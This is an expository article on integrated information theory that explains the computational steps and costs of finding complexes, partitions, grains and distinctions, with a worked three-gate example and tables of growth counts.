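# The computational cost of unfolding cause-effect structures in integrated information theory

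## What unfolding a cause-effect structure means

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects inside a physical system, such as part of the brain. In IIT, "unfolding" means working out that structure from a description of the system.

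Tononi and his co-authors start from properties they believe every experience has, such as being a single whole and having parts that are related to one another, and translate each property into a mathematical condition on a physical system. Checking whether a system meets these conditions requires calculations on a model of its causal workings, because observing its behavior is not enough.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022; final journal version 2023) sets out the current version of the theory. Its mathematics is meant to determine, for any system, "whether it is conscious, to what degree, and in what way". Whether the system is conscious depends on whether it contains a complex, a set of units whose causal power over itself is harder to divide into parts than that of any overlapping set. How conscious it is depends on a number, Φ (capital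 phi). What the experience is like depends on the Φ-structure, the full inventory of the complex's causes and effects and of the ways they overlap. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe these outputs similarly, but they think one can accept IIT without treating Φ as a single scale of how conscious a system is.

Most of what the theory aims to explain depends on the Φ-structure. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) try to explain why visual space feels extended. They break the feeling down into "spots", regions that include, overlap and merge into other regions, and then look for the same pattern among the causes and effects in a grid of units. This explanation needs the list of parts and the pattern of overlaps, which a single score for the grid doesn't provide, so a fast way to compute the number Φ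 would still leave the third question open.

### The terms, with three logic gates

A unit is the smallest part of the modelled system. It usually has two states, ON and OFF (1 and 0), and it might stand for a neuron or a logic gate. The state of the system is the list of its units' states at one moment. Time moves in steps, and each unit's state depends only on the units' states one step earlier.

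Take three logic gates, A, B and C. Albantakis and colleagues use them as a toy model of a tollbooth that counts eight coins before it opens, and they are also the worked example in PyPhi's *Getting started*, a manual page for the software that Tononi's group wrote for these calculations. A transition probability matrix (TPM) gives the probability of each next state for every present state. The gates involve no chance, so each present state has just one successor:

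| Present state (ABC) | Next state (ABC) |
|---|---|
| 000 | 100 |
| 100 | 010 |
| 010 | 011 |
| 110 | 001 |
| 001 | 000 |
| 101 | 111 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 |

To fill in such a table, one sets the system to each state in turn and records what follows. Observing the system without setting its state can mislead. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, give the example of two units that are correlated only because a third unit drives both. Changing one of the two directly would not affect the other.

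Suppose the gates are in state 100, so A is ON and the others are OFF. A mechanism is a subset of the units in its current state, tested for its own causal power. A purview is the subset of units over which the mechanism has its cause (one step back) or its effect (one step ahead). For example, let B be the mechanism and C the purview of its effect. If B is held OFF while A and C run through all their combinations equally often, C ends up OFF in three cases out of four. If B varies freely too, C ends up OFF in only half the cases, so B being OFF raises the probability from 1/2 to 3/4. The effect's score in IIT is the probability reached, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to chance: 0.75 × log₂(1.5), or about 0.44. The logarithm measures the gain over chance, and multiplying by the probability lowers the score when the effect is spread over several possible states.

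A partition divides a whole into parts by cutting causal connections. Cutting a connection means feeding the receiving end random noise instead of the sender's real state. For example, suppose the mechanism is AB and its purview is B. When A is ON and B is OFF, B is certain to be ON at the next step. With B's connection to itself cut, A alone makes that outcome only 3/4 likely, and the loss is log₂(4/3), about 0.42. This loss is the integrated information of AB over that purview, which measures the causal power that A and B have only together.

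Cutting both connections would lose 1.0. In these units, the most a partition can destroy equals the number of connections it cuts, so the relative loss is 1.0 divided by 2, or 0.5, which is higher than 0.42. Dividing by the number of connections cut allows a fair comparison between partitions that cut many connections and those that cut few. The partition with the lowest relative loss is the minimum partition, and IIT measures integrated information across it.

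The same test on the whole system gives φ_s, the system integrated information. State 100 always leads to 010, which would have probability 1/8 by chance, and only 000 leads to 100. The minimum partition that PyPhi finds replaces five of the six connections between different gates with noise, leaving only A's input to B. A then goes OFF with probability 1/2, B goes ON with probability 1, and C goes OFF with probability 1/2, so the probability of reaching 010 drops from 1 to 1/4, a loss of log₂(4) = 2. The calculation for the cause, 000, also gives 2. IIT takes the smaller of the two values, so φ_s is 2, or 0.4 relative to the maximum of 5. According to Albantakis and colleagues, the three gates together form a complex.

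A distinction is a mechanism with an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect that agree with the cause and effect of the system as a whole. For each mechanism, one finds the purviews where its cause and its effect are each most irreducible. The smaller of the two irreducibility values is the distinction's strength, φ_d. Working by hand from the table, one finds that B has a cause of strength 0.5 (A and B both OFF) and the effect already described, C OFF, so its φ_d is 0.44. A on its own fails, even though its cause and effect are irreducible, because its strongest cause has C ON, while the system's cause is everything OFF. The other six of the seven possible mechanisms pass, and their φ_d values add up to 3.12.

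A relation is a set of distinctions whose causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same states. The distinctions of AB and AC both have "all three OFF" as their cause, so they overlap on three units. A relation's strength, φ_r, is the size of the overlap multiplied by the lowest φ_d per unit among its distinctions. A distinction's φ_d per unit is its φ_d divided by the number of units in its cause and effect, counting a unit twice only if it appears in two different states. For this pair, φ_r is about 0.31. A relation can also bind three distinctions, or all six, and a single distinction counts as related to itself if its cause and effect overlap. By PyPhi's calculation, 60 of the 63 non-empty sets of the six distinctions are relations, with a combined φ_r of 17.88.

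Φ is the sum of all the φ_d and φ_r values. The φ_d values total 3.12 and the φ_r values total 17.88, which gives a Φ of 21.01 (the 0.01 difference is due to rounding). Relations contribute about 85 per cent of Φ, even in a system this small.

Albantakis and colleagues compare these gates with two other sets of three gates that count coins in the same way. One has the same φ_s of 2, but its Φ is only 3.64 because it has fewer distinctions and relations. In the other, A influences B and C but neither influences A, so its φ_s is zero and it splits into two smaller complexes. So φ_s does not determine Φ, and behaviour does not determine either. The theory's developers also rely on this second point when they argue that digital computers have no experience, or almost none, however sophisticated their programs.

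### The procedure in order

With the terms in place, the whole calculation is short to state.

1. Obtain the TPM. Choose the units, their states and the length of a time step, then establish what follows each state of the system.
2. Find the complex. Compute φ_s for the candidate sets of units, holding everything outside each candidate fixed in its current state, and keep the set that beats all those it overlaps.
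3. Find the distinctions of the complex. Test every subset of its units as a mechanism, look for its best cause and effect, and discard any that disagree with the cause and effect of the complex.
4. Find the relations. Check which sets of distinctions overlap, and how strongly.
5. Add up φ_d and φ_r to get Φ.

Strictly speaking, steps 3 and 4 are the unfolding, though people often use the word for the whole sequence. Everything after step 2 applies only to a complex. According to IIT, a set of units excluded by an overlapping set with higher φ_s has no experience of its own, so there is nothing to unfold. Worked examples tend to obscure how much depends on step 2. The PyPhi walkthrough, for example, computes φ_s for the three gates together and then continues, noting that a real search would repeat the computation for each possible subset.

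An unfolded cause-effect structure describes a system in only one state. When Albantakis and colleagues switch one unit from ON to OFF in a five-unit network, the causes, effects and strengths of several distinctions change, the number of relations rises considerably, and Φ goes up. The transition probability matrix (TPM) stays the same. A system that moves through many states therefore needs a new analysis for each one.

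### Exponential and doubly exponential growth

Several of these steps go through every subset of a set. Each unit is either in a subset or out of it, so N units have 2^N subsets, counting the empty one. This number grows exponentially, doubling with each added unit. Those subsets can themselves be grouped into collections. Since each subset is either in a collection or out of it, there are 2^(2^N) possible collections. That growth is doubly exponential, because each added unit squares the number.

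| Units (N) | Subsets, 2^N | Collections of subsets, 2^(2^N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 18 billion billion |

In IIT, a mechanism is a subset of units, so the number of possible distinctions grows exponentially with the number of units. A relation is a collection of distinctions, so the number of possible relations grows doubly exponentially.

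These are upper bounds, and real systems can fall far below them. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a six-unit network with varied connections and find 24 distinctions out of a possible 63, more than 600,000 relations, and a Φ of 6,747. They also analyse a one-way ring of six units, each copying the one before it. The ring is also a complex, with a φ_s of 1.74, but only its single units have distinctions, there are few relations, and Φ is just 7.65. Since both systems have six units, the difference evidently comes from wiring rather than size. An exhaustive search still has to evaluate the candidates that fail, however, so even a structure with few distinctions and relations can take a lot of computation to unfold. Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, analysed recordings of dozens of neurons per session in mice and rats, and pooled the neurons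 into four units because memory and processing time grow exponentially.

### Why the version matters

Two versions of the mathematics are in use, 3.0 from 2014 and 4.0 from 2023. Their steps come in a different order, which changes the amount of computation required.

In IIT 3.0, unfolding the structure came before testing the system's integration. The software described in *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) found all the distinctions of a candidate system (called "concepts" in 3.0), cut the connections running from one part of the system to the other, found all the distinctions again, and measured the distance between the two structures. It repeated this for other cuts. The smallest distance was the system's Φ, and the complex was the candidate with the highest Φ. Finding the complex by this definition therefore meant unfolding a whole structure again for every partition of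 every candidate.

In IIT 4.0, computing φ_s requires no distinctions. For the three gates, testing a partition took one cause state, one effect state and a product of three probabilities on each side. Under IIT 3.0, testing the same partition would have required a new search through all seven mechanisms with the connections cut. In 4.0, the search for distinctions starts only after the φ_s values have been used to identify the complex, and it covers only that complex.

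Some changes from IIT 3.0 to 4.0 reduced the computation, but others increased it. IIT 4.0 allows partitions into any number of parts, whereas the 3.0 procedure cut the system in two. It also counts relations explicitly, which 3.0 did not, and the number of possible relations grows doubly exponentially with the number of units in the system.

The symbol Φ also changed meaning. In 3.0 it measured how irreducible the system's structure was, and it counted only the distinctions that the minimum partition affected. Now φ_s measures irreducibility, and Φ is the total over everything in the structure. Φ can therefore be a different quantity in different papers, and a paper's date is not enough to identify which. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still gives the older procedure, whereas Onoda computes the newer sum.

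## Finding the complex: the transition table, the subsets, the partitions and the grains

Finding the complex means comparing φ_s across the possible sets of units, and calculating each φ_s requires a search over the ways to partition that set. Strictly, the comparison must also be repeated for every grain at which the units could be defined. These calculations all start from the transition probability matrix (TPM).

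### The transition table

N two-state units have 2^N joint states, so a table with the probability of every next state from every present state has 2^N × 2^N entries: 64 for the three gates, 1,048,576 for ten units and about 1.1 trillion for twenty. Albantakis and colleagues assume that, given the present state, each unit changes independently of what the others do in the same step. The probability of a joint next state is then the product of the units' separate probabilities, and the table only has to list the probability that each unit comes ON from each present state. This takes 2^N × N entries, which is 24 for the three gates, 10,240 for ten units and about 21 million for twenty.

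The description gets much shorter still if each unit has few inputs. A unit that depends on only k units needs a local truth table of only 2^k lines, because the rest of its column in the full table repeats those entries. Twenty units with three inputs each need 160 lines in total. The three gates save nothing this way, because each depends on all three, itself included, so their local tables add up to the same 24 entries as before. A formula can also replace the table. In an eight-unit network in *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), each unit's chance of being ON is a function of the weighted sum of its inputs, so 64 weights and a noise level for each unit replace 2,048 entries.

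These shorter descriptions save more storage than time. Finding the effect state of a ten-unit system requires comparing 1,024 possible next states, each of which needs its probability by chance, meaning its average probability over all 1,024 present states. Computing these averages directly involves about a million terms before any partitioning starts, however compactly the network is described.

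The entries in the transition table have to describe what happens when someone sets the units to a state. This is easy for an engineered circuit, because the design specifies how every gate responds to every combination of inputs. Describing a thousand two-input gates takes 4,000 lines, which anyone can copy from the design without switching the circuit on.

A brain has no design from which to read its transition table, so an experimenter would have to put the neurons into each joint state and see what they do next, often enough to estimate probabilities. A hundred neurons have about 10^30 joint states. At a thousand states per second, going through them once would take about 4 × 10^19 years. Knowing the wiring would help only with neurons that have few inputs, and neurons in the cortex commonly have thousands. Recordings don't solve the problem, since they contain only the states that the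 brain happened to pass through. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a causal model will in practice be incomplete, and they run their own calculations on small simulated networks.

### The candidate systems

Any non-empty subset of the units could be the complex, so N units give 2^N − 1 candidates. That is 15 for four units, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

Each candidate needs its own transition tables, with the units outside it treated as background. The effect side is simple because the background stays fixed in its present state. The cause side depends on the background's state one step earlier, which has to be inferred from the present state of the whole network. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues fixed the background in its present state on both sides. On the cause side, the 2023 version of the theory instead averages over the background's possible earlier states, weighted by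 their probability given the present state. The cause table of a two-unit candidate can therefore involve every unit in the network.

The three gates have seven candidates, few enough to work through by hand. In state 100 the results are:

| Candidate | φ_s |
|---|---|
| ABC | 2 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 0 |
| AB, AC, BC | 0 each |

Each pair has a φ_s of 0 because one of its connections makes no difference. In AB, for example, with C OFF in the background, A being ON turns A OFF at the next step whatever B does, so cutting B's connection to A changes nothing. A single unit has no parts to separate, so all the causal power it has over itself counts. C has none on the cause side, because A and B were both OFF one step earlier, which leaves C OFF whether it was ON or OFF before. The whole system is the complex because it has a higher φ_s than the other six subsets.

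The candidate with the highest φ_s need not be the largest, and a network can have more than one complex. The eight-unit network of Marshall and colleagues has 255 candidates. A single unit, F, with a strong connection to itself, has the highest φ_s, 0.49. Discarding every candidate that contains F leaves the five-unit cluster A to E with the highest φ_s, 0.12. Discarding those that overlap with this cluster leaves the pair GH, with 0.06, as the third and last complex.

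Marshall and colleagues also build up the cluster one unit at a time, from A to AB to ABC and onward. φ_s stays low for the first four sets and rises substantially only with the fifth unit, which closes a loop of strong connections. Until then, some cut always avoids the strong connections. A search that added one unit at a time and kept only additions that clearly raised φ_s could easily have stopped before the fifth. An exact search therefore has to evaluate every candidate except those that the wiring alone rules out.

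### The partitions

Computing φ_s for one candidate involves splitting it into two or more parts and choosing, for each part, whether to cut its inputs from the other parts, its outputs to them, or both. Suppose one part receives connections from the others but sends none back. Then φ_s is correctly zero, because cutting only that part's outputs changes nothing. If every connection between the parts had to be cut, the cut would disrupt the system and make it look integrated, even though that part contributes nothing to the rest.

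Write θ for a partition. Let p be the probability that the present state leads to the system's effect state, and p_θ the same probability after random noise has replaced the connections that θ cuts. The loss on the effect side is

φ_e(θ) = p × log₂(p / p_θ).

On the cause side, let r be the probability that the cause state came before the present one, q the probability that the cause state produces the present one, and q_θ the value of q after the cut:

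φ_c(θ) = r × log₂(q / q_θ).

Negative values count as zero. The smaller of the two losses is φ_s(θ). The minimum partition is the one with the lowest value of

φ_s(θ) / Σ |S_i| × |X_i|,

where |S_i| counts the units in part i, and |X_i| counts those whose influence on the part θ removes. The sum runs over all the parts and comes to the total number of connections cut. The system's φ_s is then the loss across the minimum partition, without the division.

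Marshall and colleagues prove that this divisor is the largest loss the partition could cause in any system of that size. When a unit loses x of its inputs, one averages its behaviour over the 2^x states those inputs could be in. The actual state is among them, so the probability of the outcome can fall to 1/2^x of what it was, but no lower. The loss is therefore at most x, or one for each lost connection.

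Three units can split into two or more parts in four ways: one unit against the other two (three ways), or all three apart. Each part has three options for its cuts. A split into two parts therefore has 9 versions and the split into three parts has 27, which makes 54 in total. Many of these coincide. A connection between parts survives only if the sending part has lost just its inputs and the receiving part just its outputs, and with duplicates removed there are 22 different cuts. For the three gates in state 100, working from their table gives these losses:

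| Type of cut | Number of cuts | Connections cut | Loss | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gate against two, one direction | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One gate against two, both directions | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All apart, leaving only A→B, B→C or C→A | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| All apart, leaving only B→A, C→B or A→C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| All apart, leaving two connections | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
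| All apart, leaving none | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |

Three cuts tie for the lowest relative loss, 0.4, and each has an absolute loss of 2, so φ_s is 2. The cut that PyPhi reports, which leaves only A's connection to B, is one of them. If one looked for the smallest absolute loss instead, the answer would be 1. Dividing by the number of connections also explains why it isn't enough to try splits into two parts. All nine of those come to 0.5, and the real minimum needs three parts. (In this case the value of φ_s would have survived the mistake, because IIT breaks ties between partitions in favour of the larger absolute loss.)

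For larger systems the numbers rise quickly:

| Units | Candidate systems | Ways to split the whole into two or more groups | Different cuts of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 22 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | 150 |
| 5 | 31 | 51 | 1,061 |
| 8 | 255 | 4,139 | 510,313 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,974 | 40,124,922 |

This is faster than exponential growth, in which each new unit multiplies the count by the same factor. Going from three units to four multiplies the number of cuts by about 7, and going from nine to ten multiplies it by about 9. Twenty units have roughly 52 trillion groupings, not counting the choice of direction. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) gives the order of growth as n! (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers up to n). That works as an upper limit for large systems, but at ten units the real count is still well above 10!,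 which is only about 3.6 million.

The last column counts partitions only for the whole system, but every smaller candidate with at least two units has its own. Across all candidates, there are 31 partitions for the three gates and about 117 million for ten units, for a single state of the network. Partitions are why finding a complex requires so much computation even for small networks, and much of the work on approximation aims to test fewer of them.

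### The grains

In IIT, one also has to find the units, which have been a given so far. The units of a complex in the brain could be neurons, groups of neurons or something much finer, and a time step could last a millisecond or a second. According to Albantakis and colleagues, the right grain is the one that gives the highest φ_s.

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to look for it. The method combines micro units, the smallest units that anyone can manipulate and observe, into macro units. To define a macro unit, one chooses its constituents, the number of time steps it covers, and a rule that assigns ON or OFF to every possible sequence of the constituents' states. One also allots it some of the background units, which may carry its influence from one step to the next. No two macro units in a system may share these background units. A macro unit can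 have only two states. Marshall and colleagues argue that with more, causal power that belongs to the micro units would be counted in the score of the coarser system.

The number of possible rules grows doubly exponentially, even before any relations are calculated. With v constituents and t time steps, there are 2^(vt) sequences of states, and so 2^(2^(vt)) − 2 possible rules, excluding the two that give the same answer every time. Two units have 14 rules over one step and 65,534 over two steps. Four units over two steps have about 10^77.

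One must also test a proposed macro unit by treating its constituents as a candidate system and computing their φ_s. This value must be above zero and higher than the φ_s of any system built only from some of the same material at the same or a finer time scale. Larger or partly overlapping sets may have a higher φ_s, since the unit is only a component and doesn't have to be a complex itself.

An example with four units in a square shows how the test works. Horizontal neighbours influence each other strongly, and the vertical pairs are candidate macro units. Without any vertical connection, each unit has a φ_s of 0.024 on its own and each vertical pair has 0, so the pairs fail. A very weak connection, which raises the probability of being ON by 0.01, lifts a pair's φ_s to 0.005, but the pair still fails because a single unit has a higher value. When the connection raises the probability by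 0.25, the pair passes. A test that only required φ_s above zero would have accepted the weakly connected pair, allowing a macro system to be built from parts that barely interact.

In practice the search goes in rounds. Micro units form candidate systems, the systems that pass the test become possible macro units, and these form new candidates with the remaining micro units. Each round repeats the subset and partition searches, but building up in stages reduces the number of rules. Combining four units at once over a single step allows 65,534 rules, whereas combining two pairs first and then joining them allows 14 × 14 × 14, or 2,744.

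Macro units also need their own TPM, and building it takes more than relabelling the micro table. First, noise replaces the micro connections that would let one macro unit act through another's constituents or share of the background. The modified table is then used to compute the probabilities of sequences of micro states. Averaging out the background and then translating the sequences into macro states gives the macro TPM, to which the φ_s formula applies as before.

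In several examples, Marshall and colleagues find that a system of macro units has a higher φ_s than the micro units it consists of. The micro system is then not a complex, even if it has a higher φ_s than every other set at its own grain. Published calculations often fix the grain in advance, as *System Integrated Information* did for simplicity. The sets they identify are complexes only if no other grain gives a higher φ_s.

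### The 2026 revision of φ_s

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, changed the formula for φ_s. They start from a single unit that copies its own state at every step. An experimenter can confirm the copying by setting the unit to ON and then to OFF. But left to itself, a unit that is ON stays ON. It never has an alternative, so in their view it can't make a difference to itself. The earlier formula still gives this unit a φ_s of 1, the maximum for a single unit.

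Their remedy is a further requirement, intrinsic differentiation, which measures how far a system has alternative states available to it. On the effect side it equals −log₂(p), where p is again the probability of the effect state. On the cause side one uses the probability of the cause state, r, in the same way. The older measure, of how strongly the system raises the probability of a state above chance, stays in place under the name intrinsic specification. The smallest of these four values is the system's intrinsic information, ii, and the new formula is

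φ_s = min(φ_c, φ_e, ii),

with φ_c and φ_e taken across the minimum partition. The extra computation is trivial, because p and r are already known.

In a perfectly deterministic system, the effect state has a probability of 1. Since −log₂(1) is 0, ii is 0 under the revised formula, and so is φ_s, whatever the wiring. For the three gates, φ_s drops from 2 to 0. It is also 0 for every subset of them, because with the background fixed, the subset's next state is certain. These gates therefore contain no complex to unfold at their own grain.

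Too much noise is also fatal, because a system that behaves at random doesn't specify any state. The copying unit does best in between: its φ_s peaks at 0.427, when it keeps its state with a probability of 0.744. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, derives an exact formula for a ring of n units, all in the same state, where each copies its neighbour correctly with probability η:

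φ_s = min(2η^n × log₂(2η), −n × log₂(η)).

The left-hand term is the loss across the minimum partition, which was the whole of φ_s in the 2023 version. The other term is the intrinsic differentiation. For three units they give:

| Reliability η | φ_s, 2023 formula | φ_s, revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 1.91 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

At 0.75 the old and revised values are equal. As the units become more reliable, the old value rises to its maximum while the revised value falls to zero.

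Griffith also reads the revision as giving zero for deterministic systems "by explicit design", and doesn't see why the theory should exclude them on principle. Mayner and colleagues answer with the argument from the copying unit. How convincing that is depends on whether one accepts that a state can make a difference only if it has alternatives that are actually possible. Someone who thinks it is enough that the unit would have behaved differently if it had been OFF will prefer the 2023 formula, and more computing could not settle the choice between the two formulas.

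The revision can also change which grain is selected. Mayner and colleagues revisit an example in which two noisy units, each resembling an AND gate, can combine into one macro unit. The noise increases with a parameter p. At p = 0.05, the earlier formula selected the macro unit, but the revised one selects the two micro units. The revised formula selects the macro unit only when p is above 0.096. Earlier comparisons between grains may therefore need redoing, at least for systems with little noise.

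Mayner and colleagues add that a system with few alternatives at a fine grain may have plenty at a coarser one. Many micro states can correspond to one macro state, and the background can fluctuate during a macro time step, so the next macro state may be uncertain even when the micro units are "nearly deterministic". If the micro units are exactly deterministic, the test for macro units seems to rule this out. The constituents of a macro unit must have a φ_s above zero, but when every micro unit's next state is certain, every candidate at that level has a φ_s of 0, so no macro unit can pass. Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows if one uses the revised φ_s in the test, as Mayner and colleagues do in the two-unit example. With even slight noise among the micro units, the argument no longer applies, and finding the answer would require the full search over grains.

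## Computing the distinctions: exponentially many mechanisms, each with its own search

Once the complex is known, the rest of the calculation is confined to it. Any non-empty subset of its units could be a mechanism with its own distinction, and each subset needs one search for its cause and another for its effect. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues worked out the procedure in *Mechanism Integrated Information* (2021), and Albantakis and colleagues adopted it with a few changes. The 2026 revision of φ_s by Mayner and colleagues does not change these formulas. But under that revision deterministic gates no longer form a complex at their own grain, so the examples below follow the 2023 version.

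### One mechanism, step by step

Take a mechanism M in its current state m, and a candidate purview Z for its effect. The calculation starts with how likely each next state z of the purview is, given m and nothing else. For each purview unit, one averages over all the states of the complex's units outside M, with equal weight, and then multiplies the results:

π_e(z | m) = p(z_1 | m) × p(z_2 | m) × …

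If a unit outside the mechanism drives two purview units, they tend to agree, and an ordinary joint probability would count that agreement as an effect of the mechanism. Multiplying the purview units' separate probabilities avoids this error, because it amounts to giving each connection from outside its own independent noise.

The next step picks the purview state to which the mechanism makes the most difference. This is the z with the highest value of

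ii_e(m, z) = π_e(z | m) × log₂(π_e(z | m) / π_e(z; M)),

where π_e(z; M) is the average of π_e over every state the mechanism could be in. Call the winner z′. In the 2021 version, Barbosa and colleagues looked for the winning state again under every partition, and a state could win because the mechanism made it less likely. Albantakis and colleagues choose the state once, before any cutting, and it has to be one that the mechanism makes more likely.

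Then come the partitions. A partition θ pairs parts of the mechanism with parts of the purview and replaces every connection between unmatched parts with noise. A part of the mechanism may have no purview units matched to it, and the other way round. The loss is

φ_e(m, Z, θ) = π_e(z′ | m) × log₂(π_e(z′ | m) / π_e^θ(z′ | m)),

with negative values counted as zero. As with whole systems, the minimum partition is the one with the lowest loss per connection cut, and φ_e(m, Z) is the undivided loss across it. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, prove that the number of connections cut is again the most a partition can destroy.

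No part of a partition may contain the whole mechanism along with any of its purview. Barbosa and colleagues added this rule because, without it, the minimum partition of a single-unit mechanism would always cut off its weakest purview unit, and the mechanism's integrated information would reflect only its effect on that unit. With the rule, a single-unit mechanism has just one partition, which separates it from its entire purview.

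This calculation gives φ_e for only one purview, so it has to be repeated for every other purview to find the one with the largest φ_e. The best purview isn't always the smallest or the largest. In an example from Barbosa and colleagues, unit A fully controls unit B and scores 0.69 over B alone (they use natural logarithms, so 0.69 is one bit). Adding C to the purview, which follows A fairly reliably, raises the score to 1.11. Adding D instead, which is close to random, lowers it to 0.43.

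The cause side asks how likely a past state z of the purview would have made the mechanism's present state. That probability, π_c(m | z), is a product over the mechanism's units, after averaging over the units outside the purview. Dividing it by its sum over all the purview's states gives π_c(z | m), the probability that z came before m. The loss is then

φ_c(m, Z, θ) = π_c(z′ | m) × log₂(π_c(m | z′) / π_c^θ(m | z′)).

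The purview with the largest φ_c supplies the cause, and the strength of the distinction is the smaller of the two results:

φ_d(m) = min( max over Z of φ_c(m, Z), max over Z of φ_e(m, Z) ).

A mechanism's cause and effect are often over different sets of units. In another network from the same paper, the four-unit mechanism ABCD has its best cause over A, B and F and its best effect over A, B and C. The cause scores 0.09 and the effect 0.04, so φ is the smaller of the two, 0.04.

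### A gate that needs both inputs

Suppose C becomes the XOR of A and B, so it turns ON if exactly one of them is ON. Let A be ON and B OFF, and take AB as the mechanism and C as the purview. C is then certain to be ON at the next step. Averaged over the four states of AB, its probability of being ON is 1/2, so C ON is the state to which AB makes the most difference.

If B's connection is cut, A stays ON and B's input becomes random, so C is ON half the time and the loss is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1. Cutting only A's connection gives the same loss. Cutting both also leaves C ON half the time, so the loss is still 1, but it is spread over two connections. At 0.5 per connection, the full cut is the minimum partition, and the integrated effect information is 1 bit (called an "ibit" in IIT because of the weighting by probability). If the gate's output were correct only 90 per cent of the time, the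 result would be 0.9 × log₂(1.8), or about 0.76.

A alone has no effect on C, since C is ON half the time whether A is ON or OFF. The same is true of B. Together, however, they have one bit of causal power over C. A program that tested single units first and dropped any that had no effect would never find it. The problem is worse for larger gates of this kind. If C turned ON whenever an odd number of ten inputs were ON, no set of nine or fewer would have any effect on it, but all ten together would have one bit of causal power. In general, then, a program cannot skip a mechanism because its parts have no effect on their own.

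The example covers only the effect. The mechanism's φ_d also depends on what drives A and B, and could be zero.

### A full search for one mechanism

The three-gate system from the earlier sections is small enough to search completely. The mechanism is again AB, and the gates are in state 100, so A is ON and B is OFF. There are seven purviews on the cause side and seven on the effect side. In the table, "before cutting" is the difference the mechanism makes to its chosen state compared with chance, and φ is what remains after the search over partitions.

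| Purview | Effect, before cutting | φ_e | Cause, before cutting | φ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| AB | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AC | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| BC | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ABC | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best effect is over B alone and the best cause is over all three gates, so φ_d is 0.42, the smaller of their two φ values.

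The zeros in the φ columns show why the partitions matter, since a search based only on the scores before cutting could easily give wrong results. Over the effect purview BC, AB gives the chosen state, B ON and C OFF, a probability of 1/2. If A keeps only its connection to B, and B only its connection to C, each outcome has a probability of 3/4, and the two together have a probability of 9/16. This cut raises the probability, so AB's joint effect on BC is reducible, even though it scored 0.71 before cutting. The same thing happens on the cause side over AC, where the score before cutting was 0.94, nearly the highest in that column.

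The cause over ABC also involves a tie. Two past states, 000 and 011, would each have produced A ON and B OFF with certainty, and they score the same before partitioning. Albantakis and colleagues settle such ties by evaluating the tied states under the partitions. State 000 then scores 0.5 and state 011 scores 0.21, so 000 is the cause.

### Counting the pairs and the partitions

A complex of N units has 2^N − 1 possible mechanisms. Each mechanism has 2^N − 1 possible purviews on the cause side and as many on the effect side, which makes 2 × (2^N − 1)² mechanism-purview pairs. That is 450 pairs for four units, about 2.1 million for ten and about 2.2 trillion for twenty.

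Each pair then has its own partitions. For a two-unit mechanism these are easy to count, because every purview unit keeps its connection to one mechanism unit, to the other, or to neither. A purview of three units therefore allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different cuts, and the search for AB above covered 126 cuts over its fourteen purviews. With a larger mechanism, one can divide its units into groups in many ways, and each purview unit keeps its connections to one group or to none. Counting partitions that cut the same connections only once gives these totals:

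| Units in the complex | Mechanisms | Mechanism–purview pairs | Different cuts, all pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 98 | 890 |
| 4 | 15 | 450 | 21,450 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,922 | 609,722 |
| 8 | 255 | 130,050 | about 45 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2,093,058 | about 191 trillion |

At a million evaluations per second, checking all the pairs for ten units would take about two seconds, and checking all the cuts would take about six years. Finding the complex among ten units involves about 117 million cuts across all the candidates. If all ten units belong to the complex, an exhaustive search for the distinctions checks over a million times as many cuts. These totals assume that every unit may influence every other. Where connections are missing, the wiring alone is enough to establish that some pairs are reducible, and a program can skip them.

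The number of pairs, like the number of mechanisms, grows exponentially, roughly quadrupling with each added unit. The number of cuts grows faster, by a factor of 28 from four units to five and by an average factor of 65 per added unit from eight to ten. This is still much slower than doubly exponential growth, which begins only with the relations. Descriptions of IIT that call the number of distinctions doubly exponential or "super-exponential" confuse distinctions with the partitions used to test them or with the relations among them.

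In their 2018 description of PyPhi, Mayner and colleagues list the number of partitions among the quantities that grow exponentially. This is correct for partitions into two parts, which were the usual rule at the time. A ten-unit mechanism with a ten-unit purview has about half a million such partitions. The theory now allows any number of parts, so the number of partitions grows faster than exponentially and reaches about 9.2 trillion for the same pair.

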